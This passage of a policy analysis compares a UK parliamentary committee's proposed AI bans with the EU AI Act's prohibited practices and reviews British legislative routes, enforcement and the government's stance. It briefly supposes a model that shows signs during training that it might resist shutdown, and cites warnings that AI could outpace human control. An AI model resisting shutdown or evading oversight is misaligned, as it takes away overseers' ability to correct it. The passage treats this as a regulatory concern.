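This gives companies a number they can calculate before training starts, which the committee's wording does not. But the number measures computation rather than danger, and better methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. The European Commission can therefore also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. A company whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it poses no such risk.

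Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among four risks that providers should always examine. Companies that sign it promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. That promise should rule out an uncontrollable system, as a ban would, but it leaves the judgement to the company.

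The Commission can challenge that judgement. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But the duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market, and the Act largely exempts research and development before that point. A developer that kept a dangerous model in its own laboratory could argue that the Act did not apply, whereas the committee's ban would cover the model from the start.

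### The power to stop

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee started from the same worry about controlling AI as the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the inquiry's first hearing, on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained that they had left over safety concerns, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond. The chair, Liam Byrne, said that companies could not be free to unleash dangers they cannot control.

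Four weeks later the MPs agreed *Guardrails for growth*. It finds that UK law provides no power to halt deployment and no controls on training, companies' internal use of their models, or containment. Adding these would address much of the danger that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants to prevent with a ban, including danger before release, which EU law covers poorly.

Under the Joint Committee's ban, if the London security firm found signs halfway through training that its model might resist a shutdown, its lawyers would first have to decide whether the model was "very powerful". If they thought it was, the firm might already have committed an offence, which would give it a reason to keep quiet. With a power to stop, an official could order a pause based on those signs, without anyone deciding whether the model was AGI.

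But the power to stop would be useless if the official didn't find out in time, for example because the firm hid the results and no employee spoke up. This is why the business committee's other proposals matter, especially compulsory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims and protection for whistleblowers.

A government can have both a ban and a power to intervene. Sobel's bill would let a minister order a company to stop work for renewable periods of up to six months if one of its models was approaching a dangerous level of capability, even if the company had not broken the law. Parliament could adopt that power without the bill's much broader criminal offences.

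A power to halt deployment cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have made. *Guardrails for growth* therefore calls for stronger safeguards for irreversible releases. Parliament would need a rule that applied before publication, but it could ban companies from publishing the weights of a dangerous model without banning them from training one.

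## The committee's list and the EU's list compared as law

Article 5 of the EU AI Act now contains ten bans, and the newest two took effect on 2 December 2026. The last column of the table compares the committee's proposals with each ban.

| EU ban, Article 5(1) | Nearest item on the committee's list | The committee's ban compared with the EU's |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Harmful manipulation and deception | Subliminal techniques | Narrower in the techniques it names, wider in having no harm threshold |
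| (b) Exploiting vulnerabilities | None | Absent |
| (ba) Intimate images made without consent | None | Absent |
| (bb) Child sexual abuse material | None | Absent |
| (c) Social scoring | Inappropriate profiling | Potentially wider |
| (d) Predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | Inappropriate profiling | Potentially wider |
| (e) Untargeted scraping of faces | Inappropriate use of biometric data | Matched, if Parliament treats scraping as inappropriate |
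| (f) Inferring emotions at work or in education | Emotional inference | Wider |
| (g) Inferring race, religion and similar traits from biometric data | Inappropriate use of biometric data | Matched, on the same condition |
| (h) Live facial recognition by police | Inappropriate use of biometric data | Wider or narrower, depending on Parliament's test |
| None | Very powerful AI systems | Only the committee proposes a ban |

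EU legislators usually defined a ban by a technique and a setting, purpose or harm, such as inferring emotions at work. The committee mostly named only a technology. This makes its bans look wider, but those on profiling and biometric data could cover very little if "inappropriate" is defined narrowly.

The three EU bans missing from the committee's list depend on who suffers the harm, and hardly at all on the technique. Someone who starts from a list of worrying technologies could easily overlook them, which helps to explain why they are missing.

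### Exploiting people's vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits supplying or using an AI system that exploits people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the aim or effect is to materially distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Unlike the ban on manipulation, it does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, or proof that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

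Suppose a lending app learns from a man's bank account that he usually runs out of money around the 24th of the month. On the evening of the 24th, it offers him a loan and accurately states the very high interest rate. Manipulation would be hard to prove, because the app has told him the truth. Under Article 5(1)(b), the authority could argue that the app exploits his economic situation. One loan that he repays the next month would hardly count as significant harm, but a series of loans that left him unable to pay his rent probably would. The European Commission's guidelines give a similar example, in which an algorithm aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial trouble.

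The lender could reasonably reply that people who need money are the usual customers for loans, and the Act's preamble states that ordinary, lawful advertising is not harmful in itself. The ban also covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or hardship, so an app that exploited a recent bereavement would not break it unless one of these also played a part.

The committee's ban on inappropriate profiling might cover the lending app, since the app predicts when its customer will be short of money. It would not cover a talking toy that dares every child who owns it to climb the furniture, because the toy doesn't need to profile the child, infer emotions or hide anything. The omission is surprising because the committee stresses that AI's risks are greatest for groups already at a disadvantage.

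UK law covers some of this. Product safety rules apply to toys, and the Financial Conduct Authority requires lenders to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, including vulnerable ones. Consumer law also takes account of vulnerable groups when a trader targets them. But these rules apply only where there is a product, a lender or a purchase, whereas the EU ban applies to any AI system that meets its conditions.

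### Intimate images and child abuse material

The two newest EU bans come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant mainly to simplify the AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Around the end of that year, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs. In March 2026 the EU's member states and the European Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions. The Parliament made the ban a condition of any deal (The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*). It approved the final law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*).

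The first ban covers AI that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence, for instance for police investigating a crime or people testing a system's safeguards.

Under the EU's law, a company may not supply an app designed to undress people in photographs. A general image editor is illegal only if it will foreseeably and repeatedly produce such pictures without significant technical modification, and the company has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this and correct misuse. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) suggests removing such material from the training data, training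 the model to refuse requests, filtering what it produces and acting on reports of abuse. Because the final text includes general editors without adequate safeguards, it is broader than the agreed ban as The Next Web described it, which covered tools whose "primary purpose" is to make these images.

Users break the ban only if they intend to make the forbidden material. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons, and it allows virtual fitting rooms that expose no intimate parts. Users may also change the background of an existing intimate picture, because this does not expose the person any further.

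Good safeguards make the image editor legal, so the rule for it works more like a safety duty and is not a prohibition in the committee's sense. Because the rule is in Article 5, it carries the Act's highest fines and applies a year earlier than the first rules for high-risk systems.

Britain has dealt with the same practices through criminal law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) reports that the government was criticised for its delay in bringing the offence into force, and acted after the Grok controversy. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Use and Access Act including new intimate image related offences*.

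Parliament then targeted the tools themselves in section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, headed *Purported intimate image generators*, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply something "for use as a generator" of such images. The Act became law in April, and the Home Office issued guidance to police in October, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

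A separate offence covers tools that generate child sexual abuse images. It extends to possessing such a tool, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) notes that both tool offences apply to companies as well as individuals. The same Act also requires intimate images to be taken down within 48 hours, and people who fail to comply can be criminally liable.

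British law is stricter on individuals than the EU ban is. A man who uses an app at home to make a colleague appear naked in a photograph commits an offence in England by creating the picture. He might not be breaking the EU's AI Act, because it does not bind people who use AI for purely personal purposes, though other laws could still apply.

The EU ban looks stronger against large companies. In a British court, the developer of a general chatbot with poor filters could argue that it had not supplied the chatbot "for use as" a nudification tool. Under the AI Act, the poor filters could themselves make the chatbot illegal.

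The committee raised sexualised deepfakes as a harm but did not name them in its proposed ban, perhaps because Parliament had by then legislated against both the images and the tools for making them. However, the committee complains that powerful developers pass liability on to the people who use their systems. The EU's duty to build in safeguards addresses that complaint better than the British offences do.

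### Drafting and changing the bans

Each Article 5 ban consists of elements that an authority has to prove, often followed by exceptions. A company's lawyers can check a product against these elements before launch and advise whether it is legal. They can also look for ways round the ban. An insurer, for example, might analyse transcripts of its staff's calls instead of their voices. The committee's broad wording leaves fewer loopholes, but gives companies that want to obey the law much less guidance.

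The two lists also forbid different acts. Nine of the EU's bans cover both supplying and using a system. The exception is live facial recognition. Article 5 bans only its use by police and others doing law enforcement work, so a company may still sell the cameras and software. The committee would ban only use, except in the case of very powerful AI.

The EU has deliberately made its list of bans hard to change. The Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object, but it has no such power over the bans in Article 5, so any new ban needs full legislation. That can still happen quickly. The ban on nudification went from the negotiating positions of March 2026 to the EU's Official Journal in about four months, helped by a scandal and a law that was already under negotiation.

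A British Bill could let ministers add bans by regulation, which would be faster than passing an Act. If ministers could also remove bans this way, they could legalise a tool that their own departments wanted to use. One answer would be to let regulations add bans but require an Act of Parliament to remove them.

### National security, defence and research

The AI Act, including its bans, does not apply to systems that an organisation supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A French intelligence agency could infer suspects' religion from their faces without breaking Article 5 if it used the system only for national security. If the police used the same system in ordinary criminal investigations, the Act would apply to that use.

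A second exclusion covers systems and models built solely for scientific research. A third covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Another covers foreign public authorities that use AI while cooperating with the EU on law enforcement, if their country provides adequate safeguards. British police might benefit from this exclusion. Free and open-source software is not exempt from the bans.

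The committee's recommendation, as Rijo quotes it, contains no exclusions. A Bill would probably need some, since researchers have to build emotion-reading systems to test whether they work. But a research exclusion as broad as the EU's would defeat the committee's proposed ban on developing very powerful AI.

A complete exclusion for national security would also fit poorly with the committee's reasoning. The Human Rights Act binds MI5 and the armed forces. Under the European Convention, national security can justify limiting some rights, but the security services are not wholly exempt. If a practice is incompatible with human rights whatever the safeguards, it is hard to see why an intelligence agency should be free to use it. Parliament could still decide that some secret uses are justified, but it would be conceding that the practice is not always incompatible.

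### British companies and foreign providers

The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU.

Suppose a firm in Leeds makes software that scores call-centre workers' voices for anger. If it sells the software to an insurer in Dublin for that purpose, it breaks Article 5. Keeping the software in Leeds and sending only the scores to Dublin would also break Article 5, because the insurer would be using the scores in the EU. Selling the software to an insurer in Manchester for use on British staff does not break the Act, but under the committee's proposal the insurer would break UK law by using it.

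The EU's bans restrict exports much less than imports. The bans on supply cover only the EU market, so they do not stop a French company from exporting an emotion-reading product that it could not sell to employers at home. This supports Amnesty's worry that Britain could become a dumping ground for such products.

A British ban on use would help, because the authorities can usually find the shop or employer using a product even when its maker is abroad. It would be less effective against a foreign company that offers an online service to British individuals, as the long dispute over Clearview AI suggests. The committee has not said how far its bans should apply outside the UK.

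### Fines and regulators

The maximum fine for breaking an EU ban is usually the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover, which makes it €140 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. For small and medium-sized companies the maximum is the lower figure, so it is €2.8 million for a business with a turnover of €40 million.

The Omnibus extended this lower limit to slightly larger companies, which it calls small mid-caps, but only for breaches of the Act other than the bans, as shown in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the €40 million business grew into a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, its maximum fine for a prohibited practice would rise from €2.8 million to €35 million.

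These fines are maximums, and authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, whether it was deliberate and whether the company reported it. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its public bodies can be fined. This seriously weakens bans aimed largely at public bodies, such as the one on live facial recognition, though a large fine on a police force would take money from the public it serves.

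National authorities enforce most of the bans. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for some systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those embedded in the largest online platforms, so it would probably handle a case about Grok on X. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. National authorities remain responsible for systems used by law enforcement.

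The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single independent body for the whole UK, with powers to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Its press summary does not specify a level of fine. One body would be easier for the public to find than the EU's combination of authorities, but it would have to be willing to act against government departments. A power to order a department to switch off a system might achieve more than a fine.

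### The bans in force

The first eight EU bans have applied since February 2025, but the Act's penalties for breaking them took effect only that August. Many governments were then late in appointing the authorities to enforce the Act. The Omnibus's preamble acknowledges delays in setting up national governance and says that late technical standards made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The effect of the bans is hard for outsiders to judge. Member states must report their fines and any court cases to the Commission each year, but the Act's article on penalties does not require them to publish the figures. The first Commission evaluation required to cover fines is due by August 2028. Fines would also be an incomplete measure, since a company that quietly drops an illegal product may never come to an authority's attention.

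An early dispute in Hungary shows how a ban can be hard to apply and enforce. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Rights groups argued that live facial recognition searches would break the AI Act, because attending a banned march is not one of the serious crimes for which the Act permits them. Hungary could answer that its police searched pictures afterwards, which the Act allows under weaker rules. If a government breaks a ban itself, its own regulator may be reluctant to act. The Commission can take the country to the EU's Court of Justice, but a ruling would usually come years after the march.

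The Act requires the Commission to assess each year whether the list of bans needs to change, and to send its findings to the European Parliament and the member states. Two of these assessments were due by August 2026. But the only additions to the list so far came from the Parliament and the member states, and the Commission's original Omnibus proposal did not include them. An annual review would be sensible in a British law too, but on this evidence public anger is more likely than a review to change the list.

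Rights groups and businesses have criticised the Act for nearly opposite reasons. When the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, the digital rights group Access Now called it a failure for human rights and objected to its exceptions for police, migration authorities and national security. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the EU to pause key parts of the Act for two years. They were mainly concerned about the rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, which affect far more companies than the bans do.

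The Omnibus gave the companies much of what they wanted by postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment and policing, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Rights campaigners got the new bans on intimate images and child abuse material, but the exceptions they had complained about remain.

The delay also affects practices that fall just outside the bans. The EU allows software that reads customers' emotions, and scores that help predict reoffending, partly because legislators expected the high-risk rules to control them. Those rules will not apply until December 2027. Even then, a private company's system that is already lawfully on the market can generally continue without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities will have until August 2030 to make their older systems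 comply.

### A starting point for British law

The committee calls the AI Act a "useful point of departure" for due diligence duties on companies, while its chair, Alex Sobel, says no country's approach to AI is fit for purpose. Both can be true, because a law can have useful parts and still be inadequate as a whole. The committee's praise applies only to the due diligence duties, not to the EU's bans.

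Sobel's criticism is partly fair. He wants one regulator, but the EU has divided the work among many. The Act did not ban nudification tools until this month, and it largely does not regulate AI that a company is still developing. But he also calls for a law that covers the whole supply chain, and the Act covers much of it, with different duties for providers, importers, distributors and deployers.

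The EU's duties on high-risk AI have hardly been tested, which makes them difficult to use as a model. Britain could copy how the Act divides responsibility between a developer and an employer, for instance, but it won't have evidence of how well this works until at least 2028. The bans have been in force for longer, and the Hungarian dispute and the Grok scandal have already exposed some of their weaknesses.

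A British Bill could therefore borrow more from Article 5 than the committee suggests. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities would fill a gap in the committee's list, and the rule on image generators shows how to make a developer responsible for foreseeable misuse without banning a general-purpose product. Parliament could also improve on the EU's law by requiring the regulator to publish every fine and giving it power over public bodies from the start.

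## The government's position and the prospects of a ban

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's planned laws, Labour promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" on developers of the most powerful AI models, as Rijo quotes the speech. More than two years later, ministers have not introduced an AI Bill.

Even if the government had kept its promise, the committee would not have got most of what it wants. The promise in the speech was to place "requirements" on a small group of developers, so a Bill on those lines would not have dealt with emotion inference or profiling. Even for very powerful AI, a requirement to test a model is much weaker than a ban on building it.

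The government planned to put its AI safety institute, now the AI Security Institute, on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, saw no need to change the institute's design. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that no similar body elsewhere had comparable access to models before their release.

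Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and broke up the science and technology department, which had led on AI. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported that peers asked an urgent question about what this meant for AI funding and strategy. Narayan kept the AI brief and moved to a more senior job, which is shared between the Cabinet Office and the business department and lets her attend Cabinet. The Joint Committee on Human Rights took this as a good sign and thought its evidence was still relevant because the minister was the same. But in October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

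### What Narayan told the committee

Narayan gave evidence on 25 February 2026, almost seven months before the committee published its list of bans, so members did not ask him about the five proposals. The closest question came from the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti, who asked whether there were areas of life where nobody should automate decisions about people. Narayan named none, but said data protection law already allows such processing only where it is proportionate and fair, and that it would probably fail that test in a number of areas. The committee later rejected this case-by-case approach for the categories it considered worst.

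Narayan started from the position that the law treats AI and older statistical methods alike, so an employer who discriminates using a neural network is as liable as one who uses a simple formula. Chakrabarti pointed out that the Human Rights Act binds only public authorities. Narayan replied that equality law also covers private bodies, particularly employers. That is true, but it does not help someone whose complaint is about privacy.

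She then asked which regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. Narayan mentioned the conditions that data protection law sets for automated decisions, but accepted that most regulators check compliance after release. Chakrabarti contrasted this with medicines, which need approval first. Narayan thought AI was more like the internet, and argued that early testing by the AI Security Institute, with enforcement after release, was an appropriate starting position.

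Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who attended as a guest, asked whether the government had looked for gaps in the law. Narayan had not seen a single review covering AI across the economy, and he could not speak for regulators outside his own department. He said ministers had found one gap, which was that some chatbots fell outside the Online Safety Act, and the government had sought powers in the Crime and Policing Bill to bring them in. He also cited criminal liability for developers whose AI can create child sexual abuse material. The government is therefore willing to ban a particular tool when the harm is severe and easy to describe, but it disagrees with the committee about banning whole categories.

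Narayan saw no significant obstacles to putting the Framework Convention into effect, though he said it would take an extensive programme of work. He left open whether the UK would apply the treaty to all private companies.

### The case for existing regulators

The government's position has much in its favour. Lord Wood of Anfield restated it for the government after the committee reported. In a written answer to Lord Goldsmith on 28 September, he said the UK was committed to having existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

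One advantage is that nobody has to define AI. The prison service's reconviction score uses a formula that a person could work out by hand, and a prisoner it treats unfairly has the same complaint whether or not a court would call the formula AI. If a law covered only AI, organisations might also switch to cruder methods to avoid it.

Sector regulators also know the settings in which AI is used. Inferring distress can help a patient but harm a job applicant, and a health regulator is better placed than a general AI regulator to judge its use with patients.

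The regulators largely agreed with ministers. At the committee's hearing on 4 February 2026, representatives of the equality, data protection and communications regulators said that the law for tackling discrimination by AI was mostly in place, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. They preferred a body that would coordinate their work to a single AI regulator. Four of the UK's regulators already cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, set up in 2020, but at least 13 have responsibilities related to AI.

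The regulators gave specific evidence about their funding, though they have an obvious interest in asking for bigger budgets. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which amounts to a 35% cut in real terms. On that estimate, it would need about £26 million a year to restore the budget's 2012 value. As a result, much of the regulators' enforcement is reactive. Computer Weekly reported that the three regulators also confirmed at the hearing that they could neither approve nor refuse a new AI product.

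With more money, the equality regulator could investigate more employers, but it still could not stop an employer from buying emotion-reading software. The regulators' evidence therefore supports the government's view of who should enforce the law, and the committee's view that regulators lack the power to act before harm occurs. Parliament could ban a practice without creating a new super-regulator, by leaving each existing regulator to enforce the ban in its own field.

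Ministers also worry about access to foreign technology. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and cannot risk deterring their makers. She cites Centre for the Governance of AI research which found that, compared with the US, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. These delays are a real drawback, but the UK had no AI Act, so such a law can explain only part of the EU figure. A ban on particular uses would also give developers less reason to withhold a general model than duties on the model itself would.

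Meta and Microsoft appeared before the committee on the same day as Narayan, and Google appeared at an earlier session. Computer Weekly reported that technology companies told members they would welcome more harmonised standards worldwide. A British list of banned uses copied from Article 5 of the EU AI Act would suit them fairly well, because companies that sell in Europe already have to comply with that article. The committee's proposed ban on all emotional inference would add a different rule for them to follow, and its proposed ban on very powerful AI could stop some of their research.

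### The refusal of a kill switch

The government had rejected emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems before the committee published its report. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) reported on 7 September that peers were calling for these powers, and the Cabinet Office turned the idea down within days. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model there would not prevent anyone from developing or misusing it elsewhere.

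Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is worried about the technology, agreed that a British switch would do little to protect people from superintelligences built in the US. But the Cabinet Office's argument is weaker when applied to ordinary misuse. If criminals in Britain were using an online model to attack hospitals, cutting off access could at least slow them down. Some advanced models are also developed in London, where the government could order the developer to stop.

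The same reasoning counts against the committee's proposed ban on very powerful AI. The government also told Stan's publication, The Next Web, and other media that Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill was not the right approach. The reasoning does not count against the other four proposals. For example, a call-centre worker in Leeds would benefit from a British ban on emotion inference even if every other country allowed it.

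Ministers did not rule out going further later. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This does not commit the government to act, but it suggests that ministers still considered new legislation possible.

### The missed deadline

The government's reply to the committee was due by Saturday 14 November. The following Tuesday, representatives of ten organisations wrote to Burnham and Narayan to complain that it had not appeared. The signatories included three of the committee's witnesses: tèmítópé lasade-anderson of Glitch, Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch and Alexandrine Pirlot de Corbion of Privacy International.

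Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, asks for an AI Bill with duties on everyone from developer to deployer, an independent regulator, ratification of the Framework Convention and a ban on AI technologies that are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". It does not list those technologies, which makes it easier for ten organisations with different priorities to sign but lets ministers accept the principle and dispute every example. The letter also opposes exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights. The signatories would presumably accept an exemption for a patient who wants an app to track her mood, but they would have to explain how it differed from the exemptions they oppose.

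They feared that the silence reflected a habit of overlooking human rights in AI policy. It may have a more innocent explanation, since governments often reply late to select committees and the department that gave evidence to this one no longer exists. However, Narayan was still the minister responsible, and the government made several other announcements on AI that autumn. Privacy International notes that the deadline passed "with no commitments".

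### The Prime Minister's guardrails

Those announcements were mostly about security. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. He promised a specialist team to respond when AI agents cause major incidents, and said the government would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, could better protect essential services.

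The largest change came on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other select committees. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that, if development continued on its current path, AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it. The institute called this highly uncertain. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister added that some people in the leading laboratories had become worried themselves and thought governments should intervene.

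Burnham wants to reach an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, and has proposed four principles for it. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check the developers' work, possibly from inside the laboratories. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from bad actors. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

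Burnham's central idea, that humans must always keep control of AI, is very close to the committee's reason for wanting to ban systems that could evade control. But he did not propose a ban, and the announcement contained no AI Bill. For now he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. The G20 leaders are due to meet in Manchester in November 2027, so a compact may be a year away, although Barker (2026) suspects in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that events could change Burnham's timetable dramatically.

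This is also a change from February, when Narayan welcomed governments' move from abstract, long-term dangers to harms that people already experience, such as abuse of women and girls. The new focus on control makes a law on very powerful AI more likely, but it does less for the rest of the committee's list. None of the four principles mentions discrimination, privacy or remedies, the committee's main concerns. The Budget provided another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing advanced AI and protecting public services. That is about 29 times the equality regulator's annual budget, though the money may be spread over several years.

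### Public opinion

The joint letter also cites polling, which shows wide support for regulation. *How Do People Feel About AI?* (2025), a survey of about 3,500 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. The Cabinet Office rejected a similar power, although respondents did not have to consider whether it would work against a model built abroad.

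Few pollsters have asked about bans. In January 2025, YouGov asked more than 2,000 British adults about several possible laws, and 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, which later drafted Sobel's bill, paid for the poll. YouGov's sampling methods are sound, but people can easily support a ban on an unfamiliar technology when they are not told what they might lose.

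General support for regulating AI is weak evidence that the public supports each ban on the list. The Metropolitan Police commissioner says most Londoners back live facial recognition. Ministers could therefore find that the public wants tough rules on AI but also wants the police to keep using facial recognition.

### Routes to a ban

Only an AI Bill could include all five proposals as the committee framed them, but it would be slow. The Home Office took eleven months to consult on police biometrics and respond. If ministers opened a consultation on prohibited practices in January 2027 and took as long, they would respond around the end of that year, and Parliament would still have to pass the Bill. There is time to do this before the next general election, which must take place by August 2029, but not if there are many more delays.

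Amendments to other bills are quicker, as the offences on nudification tools showed. But an amendment has to be relevant to the bill it changes, and the government can usually use its Commons majority to remove one it opposes. Amendments therefore suit narrow bans better than a general list of banned uses.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the earliest opportunity to create powers over advanced AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith describes much wider powers. In her account, if an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require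 tests and impose sanctions if the developer refused. She objects that Parliament would have little time to examine the proposals.

Even on Smith's reading, these are powers to check a model and punish a developer who does not cooperate, and they apply only if essential services are at risk. They would not make it illegal to build a superintelligence, but they suggest that the government is more willing to regulate foreign developers than its answer on the kill switch implied. The Bill had not passed by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised a further amendment about government services.

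The obvious place to restrict facial recognition is the Police Reform Bill, which would contain the Home Office's new rules for England and Wales. MPs could try to add an EU-style list of permitted purposes, or a ban on searching for people who are not suspected of a serious crime. They could also propose limits on police use of emotion inference and crime prediction, if the Bill's final scope allowed. They could not use the Bill to control how supermarkets or employers monitor staff.

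Ratifying the Framework Convention would not ban anything by itself. The government would have to lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and could then normally ratify it if neither House objected. Once in force for the UK, however, the treaty would require ministers to assess the need for bans, which is some of the work that Narayan had not seen anyone do.

Regulators could act without a new Act of Parliament by issuing codes or guidance. The data protection regulator could state that emotion inference at work will almost never be fair or proportionate, and could order individual employers to stop, as it did with Serco over its fingerprint scanners. But a code can only explain or apply existing law. An employer that ignored it would not be breaking a specific ban, and could challenge the regulator's view in a tribunal.

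| Route | Subliminal techniques | Emotional inference | Inappropriate profiling | Inappropriate biometrics | Very powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Bill | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No | No | No | No | Testing and sanctions |
| Police Reform Bill | No | Possibly, for police | Possibly, for police | Limits or a ban, for police | No |
| Framework Convention | Duty to assess | Duty to assess | Duty to assess | Duty to assess | Duty to assess |
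| Regulators' codes | Little beyond broadcasting and advertising | Guidance and orders | Guidance and orders | Guidance and orders | Little |

On present plans, limits on police facial recognition are the most likely of the committee's proposals to become law, because the government has already promised legislation. However, its version would permit much that the committee objects to. Some control over very powerful AI also looks fairly likely, but testing and reporting duties would probably come before any ban. Another serious incident could change that quickly. Bans on subliminal techniques and on emotion inference by private companies are the least likely, because they would probably have to wait for an AI Bill that ministers have not promised since 2024.
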